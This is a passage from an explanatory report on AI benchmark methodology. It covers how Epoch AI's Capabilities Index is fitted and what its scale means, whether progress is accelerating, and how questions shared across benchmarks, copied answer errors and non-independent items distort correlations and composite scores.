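A small linking set makes the scale depend on the peculiarities of a few models. Suppose L's developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard benchmark, and L scored 0.50 there instead of 0.12. The hard benchmark would then appear to have a difficulty of 1 instead of 2. Model B, which scored 0.50 on it, would drop from 2 to 1 and appear no better than L, although B's answers haven't changed. Adding linking models reduces this error only if they aren't all unusual in the same way. With nine ordinary linking models alongside L, and a simple average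 of the ten difficulty estimates, the error would shrink from 1 to 0.1. If all ten came from the same developer and had the same training, it would stay at 1.

The models used to link two tests can also be too weak for the harder one. If they all score between 0.01 and 0.02 on it, small errors in those scores cause large errors in its estimated difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports this problem for the newest benchmarks, which few models do well on, and says their difficulties are probably somewhat overestimated.

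That paper's data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. The gaps are worst between old and new tests. GPT-2 would get 0% on FrontierMath's very hard problems, and a recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Neither result would reveal much, so the two benchmarks have to be linked through others of intermediate difficulty. Errors build up along such a chain. If each of five links had an independent error of 0.3 units, the typical error across the whole chain would be about 0.7 units.

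Ignoring missing results is also safe only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. Developers may publish only their model's good results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. In the 2025 paper, the researchers kept only the best result when a model had results from several test set-ups, which may add another bias because it tends to favour models that people tested more often.

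Too little overlap can make scores impossible to compare. For example, according to an online reference page on Epoch AI, scores from Anthropic's internal version of ECI aren't comparable with the public ones.

### How Epoch AI calculates ECI now

Epoch AI's overview of the index includes 41 benchmarks, compared with 38 in the paper. Globaia now describes ECI as combining more than fifty, so the total may have grown since.

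The method has also changed since the paper, which used the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to a list of reports on its *Alexander Barry* page. Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity instead of one best value. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published ECI is the average of a language model's plausible values, and its error bar is a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

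To qualify for a score, a model now needs at least four benchmark results between 0.1 and 0.9, after adjustments such as the one for guessing. Once it qualifies, all its results count, including those near 0 or 1. The model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and σ<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's noise level (a different use of σ from the S-curve), then

standard deviation = 2σ<sub>b</sub>√(μ(1 − μ))

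For a noise level of 0.1, typical errors are 0.10 around an expected score of 0.5 and 0.06 around an expected score of 0.9.

These formulas imply that a benchmark's influence on a model's ECI is roughly proportional to α<sub>b</sub>²μ(1 − μ)/σ<sub>b</sub>². A benchmark counts for more if its slope is steep, its noise is low, or the model's expected score is near the middle of the range. If two benchmarks have the same slope and noise, one where the model is expected to get 50% has about 13 times the influence of one where it's expected to get 98%. The weights therefore differ from model to model, whereas the Intelligence Index uses the same weights for every model. For example, FrontierMath may matter a great deal to the ECI of a leading model and hardly at all to that of a small one that can't solve any of it.

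Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range of ECI scores.

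The index isn't neutral even though its weights are calculated statistically. Somebody still chooses the benchmarks, and the fit gives more weight to tests that separate models well, which may not be the tests that matter most to a user. A hospital choosing a model might care about a noisy medical benchmark to which the formula gives little weight. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. ECI excludes tests that produce Elo ratings because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

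The error bars are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. These figures from Epoch AI use data from 1 September 2026, before the move to the Bayesian model, and come from refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | none, fixed |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none, fixed |
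| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The 1.4-point gap between the last and third-last of these is too small to mean much. Scores for some older models are far less certain. For example, the interval for one small model from 2023, a version of StableLM, is 33 to 72.

The order of two models can be clear even when their intervals overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because Epoch AI uses them to define the scale, so any error in the distance between them affects every other model's score. If the fit overestimated that distance by 5%, a model that belonged at 162 would appear at about 160.5. Models with similar scores would drop by similar amounts, so the gaps between them would hardly change. Comparisons of two models should therefore use the uncertainty in the difference between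 their scores, which can be smaller than the separate intervals suggest. Epoch AI gives direct comparison of models as one reason for its new method.

The intervals are also calculated as if the model's assumptions were true, so they don't account for the possibility that there are several abilities or that benchmarks follow differently shaped curves.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

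The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Multiplying them all by 10 also changes nothing if we divide the slopes by 10. If we multiply by 10 and then add 100 in the earlier example, the models move from 1 and 2 to 110 and 120, the benchmarks move from 0 and 2 to 100 and 120, and the slopes become 0.2. The first model's predicted score on the easy test is still σ(0.2 × (110 − 100)) ≈ 0.88.

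Someone therefore has to pick a zero and a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. ECI puts the same two models at 150 and 130. The gap between them is 0.84 units in the paper and 20 points in ECI, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points. This conversion works fairly well for other models too. GPT-4, at 1.60 in the paper, should have an ECI of about 125, and its September figure was 126.

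Statements like "GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are therefore meaningless. The 15% comes from comparing scores of 150 and 130, and the same calculation on the paper's scale gives 46%. Ratios of differences, however, don't depend on the choice of zero and unit. If one model's lead over another is twice as large as a third model's lead over a fourth, that is true on both scales, as it would be for temperature differences in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

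### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI goes further and describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal increases in capability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If the benchmark's slope is 2, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. One unit can raise a model's score from 0.12 to 0.50 (odds of 0.14 to 1), and the next from 0.50 to 0.88 (odds of 1 to 7.4). But multiplying the odds by the same factor doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain in ability.

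We can see this by relabelling every capability C as X = exp(C) and every difficulty D as Y = exp(D). The formula then becomes

score = X<sup>α</sup> / (X<sup>α</sup> + Y<sup>α</sup>)

This makes exactly the same predictions for every model and benchmark, but it changes capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 to about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so two equal steps become steps of 4.7 and 12.7. If three models with these capabilities came out a year apart, progress would be steady on the original scale and exponential on the new one, and we couldn't tell from any benchmark result which scale was right.

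A similar conversion is already used for "time horizon", the research organisation METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability score. The paper also estimates that leading models gain 0.55 units of C a year. At that steady rate, their time horizon would multiply by about 7.6 every year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that graphs of the two measures over time are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither measures capability itself.

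The essay also points out that the S-curve determines the size of the intervals on the ECI scale, much as the bell curve does for traditional IQ scores. IQ testers rank people by their results and then convert the ranks into a bell-shaped distribution, so the intervals are equal by definition. A different curve would give ECI different intervals. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, whereas with the S-curve it takes twice the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that both curves fit about equally well, explaining 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation in scores.

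People's impressions don't settle the question either. When the fit included older data, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times as large as the first, though many people found it less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made progress feel more gradual, and warns that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Another possible explanation is that a unit higher up the scale represents less of what people care about.

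### What this does to claims of acceleration

Several analyses have found that progress sped up in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 ECI points a year at the same date. By September 2026, Epoch AI reported 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for other models.

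A gradual acceleration in ECI is weak evidence that ability itself is accelerating, because relabelling the scale can turn steady progress into exponential progress. A sudden change in slope is better evidence, because smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. If the slope doubles on one scale, it also doubles on the other. But researchers can only estimate these slopes from models released over months or years, and over such a period stretching the scale can change the ratio between them.

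The essay on the y-axis raises a more serious objection. Benchmark makers design tests to separate the models of their time. If the tests that became important after 2024 followed a differently shaped curve from the older ones, a fit that assumes one shape for all of them could stretch the upper part of the scale and produce an acceleration that never happened. METR's time horizon might suffer from a similar artefact, which would make its agreement with ECI less reassuring. Without assuming a common shape, we can still rank the models but not say how far apart they are.

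It's hard to say how large this problem is. According to the essay, the exact choice of curve is fairly minor, because replacing ECI scores with simple ranks gives similar results (correlation about 0.97). But the worry is mainly that benchmarks change over time, and replacing a single curve for all benchmarks with another can't rule that out. Refitting the index with different curves for old and new benchmarks would be a better test.

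Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and the maths index, but not in an index built from WeirdML. The three that accelerated focus mostly on programming and maths, where developers can train models more easily because they can check answers automatically. WeirdML may differ because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The WeirdML result also relies on only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

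*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested its method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with no acceleration, and the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the paper's own threshold of 2. Benchmark scores probably did start improving faster around 2024, especially in maths and programming. But this doesn't establish that AI ability is now growing twice as fast, because nobody has shown that the unit used is the right one for measuring ability.

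## Finding questions that appear in more than one benchmark

All the methods for combining scores treat each benchmark as separate evidence. But if two benchmarks share some questions, a model's answers to those questions count twice, and its two scores agree partly because they include the same answers. Many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused older questions. So before the imaginary firm interprets a correlation between its maths, coding and science tests, it should look for shared items, meaning questions that appear verbatim or nearly so in more than one of them.

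### How benchmarks come to share questions

Sometimes the same question appears word for word in two benchmarks. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. One problem is to find how many even positive integers are less than *ab* if *a* is 7 and *b* is 13. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that the identical question is in the maths part of MMLU. We can't tell from the match alone whether the question was copied from one benchmark into the other or taken from the same competition for both.

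Other benchmarks are subsets of larger ones. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, by the count in *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), and BIG-bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 of them. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BBH's makers chose these 23 by dropping tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human results to compare with, or answers that a simple rule couldn't grade. They also dropped every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater. MATH also has a popular subset, MATH500. According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI curated its 500 problems, which make up 4% of the full set.

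A "hard" or "pro" version can mix old questions with new ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, started from 13,937 MMLU questions and discarded 5,886 that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. After expert review and the addition of questions from three other sources, MMLU-Pro had 12,032 questions, of which 6,810 (57%) came from MMLU. The proportion varies enormously by subject:

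| Subject | Questions in MMLU-Pro | From MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,101 | 100% |
| Health | 818 | 100% |
| History | 381 | 100% |
| Maths | 1,351 | 63% |
| Physics | 1,299 | 32% |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 16% |
| Engineering | 969 | 7% |

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which questions it shares with other benchmarks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that replaces each of the 23 tasks in BBH with a new, harder one, although its name suggests a subset of BBH. The new tasks don't repeat BBH's, but they can still share questions with other benchmarks. For example, the causal reasoning task includes stories from an earlier published dataset.

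Corrected and translated editions of a benchmark share nearly all their content with the original. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. It confirms 668 questions as they stood, revises 1,143, and sets aside 689 as uncertain. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* lists eight editions of Global MMLU, a translation of MMLU into languages including Arabic and Kyrgyz. Each edition has 14,042 questions, the same number as MMLU's test set.

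Finally, two teams can separately take questions from the same exam or website. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes its national exam papers, and most of the questions in TMMLU+, a test of about 23,000 questions in Traditional Chinese, come from them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, built a much larger benchmark from 15 years of the same papers. They removed 2,948 questions that matched TMMLU+. Of the 629,343 questions they extracted from the exams, 265,736 were reprints from earlier years.

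### What BenchHub's search found

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 questions in 10 languages. BenchHub's developers ran the broadest of these searches, looking for overlap among the English benchmarks and, separately, among the Korean ones.

They used a program that turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the questions have little in common. The researchers then counted a question as having a "twin" in another benchmark if the similarity reached a threshold, for which they tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For benchmarks A and B and a broad subject such as science,

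twin rate = (A's science questions with a twin among B's science questions) / (all of A's science questions)

Comparing questions only within a subject stops two benchmarks from looking alike just because both contain a lot of science. But it misses near copies if the labelling program, which gets the broad subject right about 87% of the time, puts them in different subjects.

At a threshold of 0.9, the English benchmarks contained 285 pairs of matching questions. The count hardly changed between thresholds of 0.98 and 1.00, from which the researchers concluded that most pairs were identical text, not paraphrases. Nearly all of them came from three pairs of benchmarks:

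| Benchmarks | Identical pairs | Questions in each |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and SeaEval | about 100 | 14,042 and 275 |
| GSM8K and ToolQA | about 100 | 1,319 and 1,545 |
| MATH and MMLU | about 80 | 4,521 and 14,042 |

The benchmark sizes are for the versions in BenchHub. If each match involves a different question, the hundred or so questions that SeaEval shares with MMLU make up more than a third of SeaEval but less than 1% of MMLU. Because the twin rate depends on which benchmark's size is the denominator, anyone checking a pair of benchmarks should calculate it both ways.

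GSM8K and ToolQA are the more worrying pair for interpreting correlations. GSM8K tests maths, while ToolQA tests whether models can answer questions with the help of external tools. About 6% of the ToolQA questions are GSM8K questions, so scores on the two would agree to some extent even if the skills were unrelated. This makes a correlation between them weaker evidence that the same ability lies behind maths and tool use.

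The total of 285 pairs is small for a collection of this size, and it is not a good estimate of how much benchmarks overlap in general. BenchHub includes BBH but not the rest of BIG-bench, and MMLU but not MMLU-Pro, which alone would add thousands of shared questions. A composite that includes several editions of one benchmark can therefore have far more overlap than BenchHub.

### How shared questions inflate a correlation

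A simple calculation shows how much shared items affect the correlation between two tests' scores. Suppose one test has *n*<sub>1</sub> items, another has *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *k* items are on both. Every item has the same variance across models, which we can set to 1, and any two different items have a correlation of *r*. A model's score on each test is the number of items it gets right.

The variance of the first score is the sum of the items' own variances, *n*<sub>1</sub>, plus a covariance of *r* for each of the *n*<sub>1</sub>(*n*<sub>1</sub> − 1) ordered pairs of different items. That comes to *n*<sub>1</sub>(1 + (*n*<sub>1</sub> − 1)*r*), and the same reasoning applies to the second score. For the covariance between the two scores, we pair every item on one test with every item on the other, which gives *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> pairs. In *k* of them an item is paired with itself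 and contributes 1, and each of the others contributes *r*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = [*k* + (*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> − *k*)*r*] / √[*n*<sub>1</sub>(1 + (*n*<sub>1</sub> − 1)*r*) · *n*<sub>2</sub>(1 + (*n*<sub>2</sub> − 1)*r*)]

If two 100-item tests share 30 items and different items are unrelated (*r* = 0), the formula gives a correlation of 30/100, or 0.30. Without shared items, the correlation would be 0. With *r* = 0.01, the numerator is 30 + 9,970 × 0.01 = 129.7 and the denominator is 100 × 1.99 = 199, so the correlation is 0.65. Without shared items, it would be 100/199, or 0.50. With *r* = 0.05, sharing items raises the correlation from 0.84 to 0.89.

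If two tests are the same length, sharing 30% of their items closes 30% of the gap between 1 and the correlation they would have without the shared items. This raises a correlation of 0.50 by 0.15, but a correlation of 0.84 by only 0.05.

The value of *r* depends on the models in the table as well as the items. In a table that runs from GPT-2 to the newest models, the strong models get most items right and the weak ones get most wrong, so almost any two items correlate. Among models of similar strength, whether a model gets one item right barely predicts whether it will get another right. If all the items are equally hard and the average model gets half of them right, *r* equals the variance of the models' true accuracies divided by 0.25. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points gives *r* = 0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01.

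| Spread of true accuracy (standard deviation) | *r* | Correlation, nothing shared | Correlation, 30 of 100 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 points | 0.0016 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 11 points | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 22 points | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

So overlap does the most harm in comparisons of similar models, such as the five or six leaders that a buyer is choosing between. An analyst who tests its effect on models released over many years may find that removing the shared questions changes almost nothing, and wrongly conclude that they don't matter for the leaders either.

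Shared questions raise the correlation less when tests are longer, because luck on individual items averages out. For tests the size of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with a spread of 5 points, the formula gives a correlation of 0.99 even without shared questions, so sharing can barely raise it. With a spread of only 1 point, sharing raises it from 0.84 to 0.92.

The formula assumes that a model gets the same result on a shared item both times, but its answer can change between runs, or because MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options where MMLU offers four. If the two results for a shared item correlate at 0.6 instead of 1, the spurious correlation in the case of *r* = 0 falls from 0.30 to 0.18. A corrected answer key can also lower the correlation, because a model that correctly answers an originally mislabelled question is marked wrong on the old edition and right on the new one.

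Assuming that every pair of different items has the same correlation hides a more serious problem. Imagine a test of 100 maths questions and a geography test made up of 70 geography questions and 30 copied from the maths test. Suppose items on the same subject have a correlation of 0.2, and items on different subjects have none. The two tests then have a correlation of 0.39, although maths and geography are unrelated. Making both tests ten times as long in the same proportions leaves the correlation at 0.39, because extra length reduces the effect of luck but 30% of the geography test is still maths.

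Psychologists met this problem long before language models. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which dates from the 1940s, asks people whether hundreds of statements are true of them. Most of its original scales consist of statements that patients with a particular diagnosis answered differently from other people. The same statement could distinguish several groups of patients, so it often counted towards several scales. By the 1950s, critics were warning that the shared statements would make scales correlate whatever the people taking the test were like. Any common factors found behind the scales might then reflect the shared statements rather than personality. Later researchers produced scoring keys that assign each statement to a single scale.

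The original MMPI scales share some items, which is defensible because different disorders have symptoms in common. A statement about poor sleep, for example, may belong on two scales. Similarly, a word problem can be a fair question for both a reading test and a maths test. But the two tests then correlate partly because their makers chose to use the same question, so the correlation should not be cited as evidence that reading and mathematical ability are related.

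### Extra weight, copied errors and shared leaks

Repeated questions also distort the composite score itself, because they count more than once. Suppose two tests of 100 questions have 30 in common. Model A answers 24 of the shared questions correctly, and 35 of the other 70 on each test. Model B answers 15 of the shared questions correctly, and 42 of the other 70 on each test. A leads with 59 on both tests to B's 57. If each of the 170 different questions counted only once, B would lead with 99 correct answers to A's 94.

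When real benchmarks share questions, the extra weight falls on particular subjects and difficulty levels. In an equal average of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a question in both has about 2.2 times the influence of one only in MMLU. Every law question in MMLU-Pro comes from MMLU, compared with 7% of the engineering questions, so this average double-counts law much more than engineering. It also gives extra weight to questions that small models tended to get wrong in 2024. A composite's makers might want difficult law questions to count for more, but they should make that choice deliberately.

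Benchmark developers who copy a question without reviewing it usually copy its answer too, along with any errors in either. Experts who reviewed the questions for Wang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro found 350 MMLU questions with wrong answers and another 385 that were unsuitable, for example because they referred to a missing image.

Reviews miss some errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for mislabelled questions by fitting an IRT model to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models are normally more likely to give the official answer, so if they are less likely to give it, that answer may be wrong. A language model weighed up several strong models' judgements of the 200 most suspicious questions and judged 95% to be mislabelled, leaving out questions it considered subjective. Its judgement doesn't prove that the labels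 are wrong, because strong models can share a mistake.

Land and Bikel traced some of the errors to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, whose questions later benchmarks had copied. One of these later benchmarks is JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers. The 102 questions in its knowledge section rely on MMLU-Pro's answers. Its makers had a language model recheck those answers and dropped the questions where it disagreed, but Land and Bikel's method still flagged 14 of the 97 it could analyse. MMLU-Pro took more than half of its questions from MMLU, so an error in MMLU can be copied into MMLU-Pro and then into JudgeBench.

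These errors affect the best models most. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that a larger share of GSM8K questions was mislabelled or poorly written than leading models reportedly got wrong. At that level of accuracy, the difference between two models' scores may depend on which model more often matches the errors in the answer key. A second benchmark that copies the key will appear to confirm the difference.

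A leak can also affect other benchmarks that contain the same questions. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) traced the origins of datasets that developers use in the later stages of training and found that 19 of them contained material from benchmarks, including TheoremQA and SciBench. MMLU-Pro takes 598 of its questions from TheoremQA and 541 from SciBench. Training on leaked TheoremQA questions could therefore also raise a model's MMLU-Pro score, even if the training data contained nothing labelled MMLU-Pro. How much leaked answers raise scores is a separate question, but the two scores would rise together and seem to corroborate each other.

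### A procedure for finding and removing shared questions

The firm can start by matching text exactly. A program should first remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, then look for identical questions within and between benchmarks. The order of the options often causes trouble in multiple-choice questions, so Huang and colleagues sorted the options before comparing them. They also learned to compare answers by their text instead of their letters. Comparing letters made 322 groups of duplicates within TMMLU+ seem to have conflicting answers, but comparing the text showed that only one did.

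Whether to compare the answer options as well as the question text depends on the purpose of the search. MMLU-Pro added new options to most of the MMLU questions it kept, so a program that requires the options to match would miss most of the overlap. A program that ignores the options will find these questions but will also match unrelated ones that begin "Which of the following statements is correct?" It is probably best to run the search both ways and have a person check the pairs that only one version finds.

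The next step is to search for near copies, and the difficulty is choosing a threshold. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compared its 420 new questions with every question in the MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K test sets, nearly 6.8 million pairs. It measured similarity by shared words, by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and by embeddings. It didn't average the three scores, because 0.80 on one scale doesn't mean the same thing as 80 on another.

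They also measured how similar each benchmark's questions were to their nearest neighbours, as a baseline for how similar two questions on the same topic normally are. Between 90% and 98% of the new questions were less similar to the benchmark than a typical benchmark question was to its nearest neighbour. To check the search, they planted five copied questions from each benchmark among their own. This is a good idea, but the copies were verbatim, so they only tested whether the search finds exact matches. The firm should also plant some reworded questions and some with changed numbers.

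Some tools for comparing benchmarks are not designed to find shared questions. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) estimates how similar two benchmarks are in meaning by repeatedly drawing random samples of equal size from each. This is a sensible way to compare topics, but to match the size of SeaEval, each sample from MMLU would contain only 275 of its 14,042 questions, and on average about two of the hundred that the benchmarks share. The paper also measures overlap in performance, as the correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks. This can't identify shared questions either, because models can have the same ranking on two benchmarks with no text in common.

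BenchHub has a similar limitation. Its download tool reduces duplicates by choosing questions spread out across a map of embeddings. In a test with 60 planted copies among thousands of maths questions, each batch it selected contained at most one duplicate. This helps someone who wants a varied test, but the firm needs a list of the copies to correct its correlations.

Checking provenance means finding out where each benchmark's questions came from. The firm should read the paper or documentation for each benchmark, record its sources, and then do the same for those sources. This can reveal overlap that a text search would probably miss. For instance, the documentation for a translated edition will normally name the original, even though the two may share no words. Documentation is often incomplete, so the firm should check provenance as well as running the text search.

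Once the firm has a list of shared questions, it should remove each from one of the benchmarks. Removing the 6,810 MMLU questions from MMLU-Pro leaves 5,222, with none on law, history, philosophy or health. Removing them from MMLU instead leaves about 7,100, most of which were easy for small models. Either way, the reduced benchmark is a different test from the original. With this much overlap, it would often be better to leave one benchmark out of the composite. If only 80 questions out of several thousand are shared, removing them from either benchmark does little damage. If one version of a question has a corrected answer, the firm should keep that version.

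The last step is to recalculate the correlations and the ranking without the shared questions. Removing questions makes a test shorter and therefore noisier, which lowers its correlations even if the questions were harmless. To separate this effect from that of sharing, the firm can compare the result with what happens when it removes the same number of unshared questions at random, repeating this many times. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.01, removing the 30 shared questions from one test reduces the correlation from 0.65 to 0.46, while removing 30 unshared questions leaves it at 0.65. The difference is therefore due to sharing, although a full-length test with no shared questions would have reached 0.50. The firm should do this separately for the top models, where the effect is likely to be largest, and report any that change places.

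### What text matching misses

A search for similar text can miss a question that somebody has translated, reworded or turned from multiple choice into free response. Two maths problems may differ only in their numbers but require different calculations, or have the same solution despite completely different wording. Embeddings help find paraphrases, but they also give high scores to different questions on the same narrow topic, so lowering the threshold brings in more false matches. Two questions can also test the same fact without being copies, and finding this kind of dependence requires other methods.

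It is also easier to notice what a filter wrongly removes than what it fails to catch. Huang and colleagues used a different filter to remove questions that relied on a missing picture. It removed 6,113, and they thought they had solved the problem. When they reviewed all 148 subjects again, they withdrew another 2,180 questions, mostly for the same reason. There is no reason to expect a filter for duplicates to be much better. Even if the firm can't read every question, it can have people compare a random sample of pairs just below the threshold and use the number of copies they find to estimate how many the filter missed.

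### When sharing is useful

Exam boards sometimes reuse questions, called anchor items, across versions of an exam so that they can compare candidates who took different versions. With language models, researchers can usually link two tests through models that have been run on both. But developers withdraw old models, so anchor items may become the only way to link the tests.

Suppose a 2024 benchmark and a 2026 benchmark share 20 questions of roughly equal difficulty, called anchor items. A model that is no longer available scored 60% on the 2024 benchmark and answered 10 anchor items correctly. A new model scores 60% on the 2026 benchmark and answers 16 anchor items correctly. Despite the equal total scores, the anchor items suggest that the new model is stronger and the 2026 benchmark is harder. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the IRT formula puts the new model ahead by ln(0.8/0.2)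 − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 1.4 units. The typical error in this estimate is about 0.7 with only 20 anchor items, so linking real benchmarks would require more.

Anchor items must also be absent from the models' training data. If some of them were in the new model's training data and it would otherwise have answered only 13 correctly, its real lead would be 0.6 units, almost 0.8 less than the anchors indicated. If other new models had been trained on the same questions, the whole 2026 scale would be too high. Questions that have been public since 2024 are especially likely to be in training data, so it makes sense to keep anchor items private. The answer keys must also be right, and the wording must be the same on both tests. HLE-Verified, for example, confirmed 668 questions without changes and revised 1,143, and the unchanged questions would be better candidates for anchors.

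Makers should also declare which items are anchors, so that analysts can use them to link the two scales and exclude them from one benchmark when calculating correlations or composites. MMLU-Pro's makers partly did this by publishing how many questions in each subject came from MMLU. All 1,101 of its law questions did. Without those counts, someone might have taken good results on both benchmarks' law questions as independent confirmation of models' legal knowledge.

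## Finding questions and models that are not independent

Questions can still depend on each other after copied ones are removed. Two questions about the same passage may have no wording in common, but a model that misreads the passage will probably get both wrong. If the imaginary firm counts those answers as separate evidence, its score will look more precise than it is. The models in its table may not be independent either, since many may be near copies of each other.

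### What local independence requires

Local independence applies to individual items as well as to whole benchmarks: once ability is held fixed, the answers should be unrelated. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) states it as a product of probabilities:

P(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> | θ) = P(x<sub>1</sub> | θ) × P(x<sub>2</sub> | θ) × … × P(x<sub>n</sub> | θ)

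where x<sub>i</sub> is the result on item *i* and θ is ability. Take a group of models with equal ability, each with a 60% chance of answering either of two questions correctly. If the questions are locally independent, about 36% of the models should get both right (0.6 × 0.6). If 50% do, something other than ability connects the answers. There are many candidates:

| What the questions share | How it connects the answers |
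|---|---|
| A passage | A model that misreads it gets several questions wrong |
| A subject | Training on a lot of legal text helps with every law question |
| An author | The writer's habits, such as making the correct option the longest, recur |
| A template | A model that can solve one version can usually solve versions with other names and numbers |
| An answer format | A model that tends to answer "Yes" gains wherever "Yes" is correct |
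| A grader | A grading program that gives long answers higher marks does so on every question |

Some of these are flaws in the test, but a shared subject might reflect a real second ability, and we can't tell which from the statistics alone.

The usual check is Yen's Q3. The analyst fits an IRT model, subtracts each predicted chance of success from the actual result, and correlates the differences for each pair of items. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a test for students, describes a common practice of examining pairs with correlations above 0.2. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to the separate criteria used to grade answers to one prompt. It sets its threshold at the value that only 5% of pairs exceed in simulated data that satisfy local independence. *AI Cartography* (2026) instead uses the modification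 index to test for dependence between benchmark items.

Some popular benchmarks do well on this check. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated Q3 for five of them using thousands of models. The share of question pairs with Q3 above 0.2 ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K to 2.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the average Q3 was close to zero on all five. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well. But the average would be near zero in any case, because the fitted ability absorbs most of the correlation that all the questions share. A threshold of 0.2 also misses weak dependence, which can matter a great deal when it affects many pairs.

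### How much information the dependence removes

Suppose a test's items come in clusters of *m*, and the scores of any two items in the same cluster have a correlation of *c*. By the same variance calculation as for tests with shared questions, the variance of the average score is then larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, attributes this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

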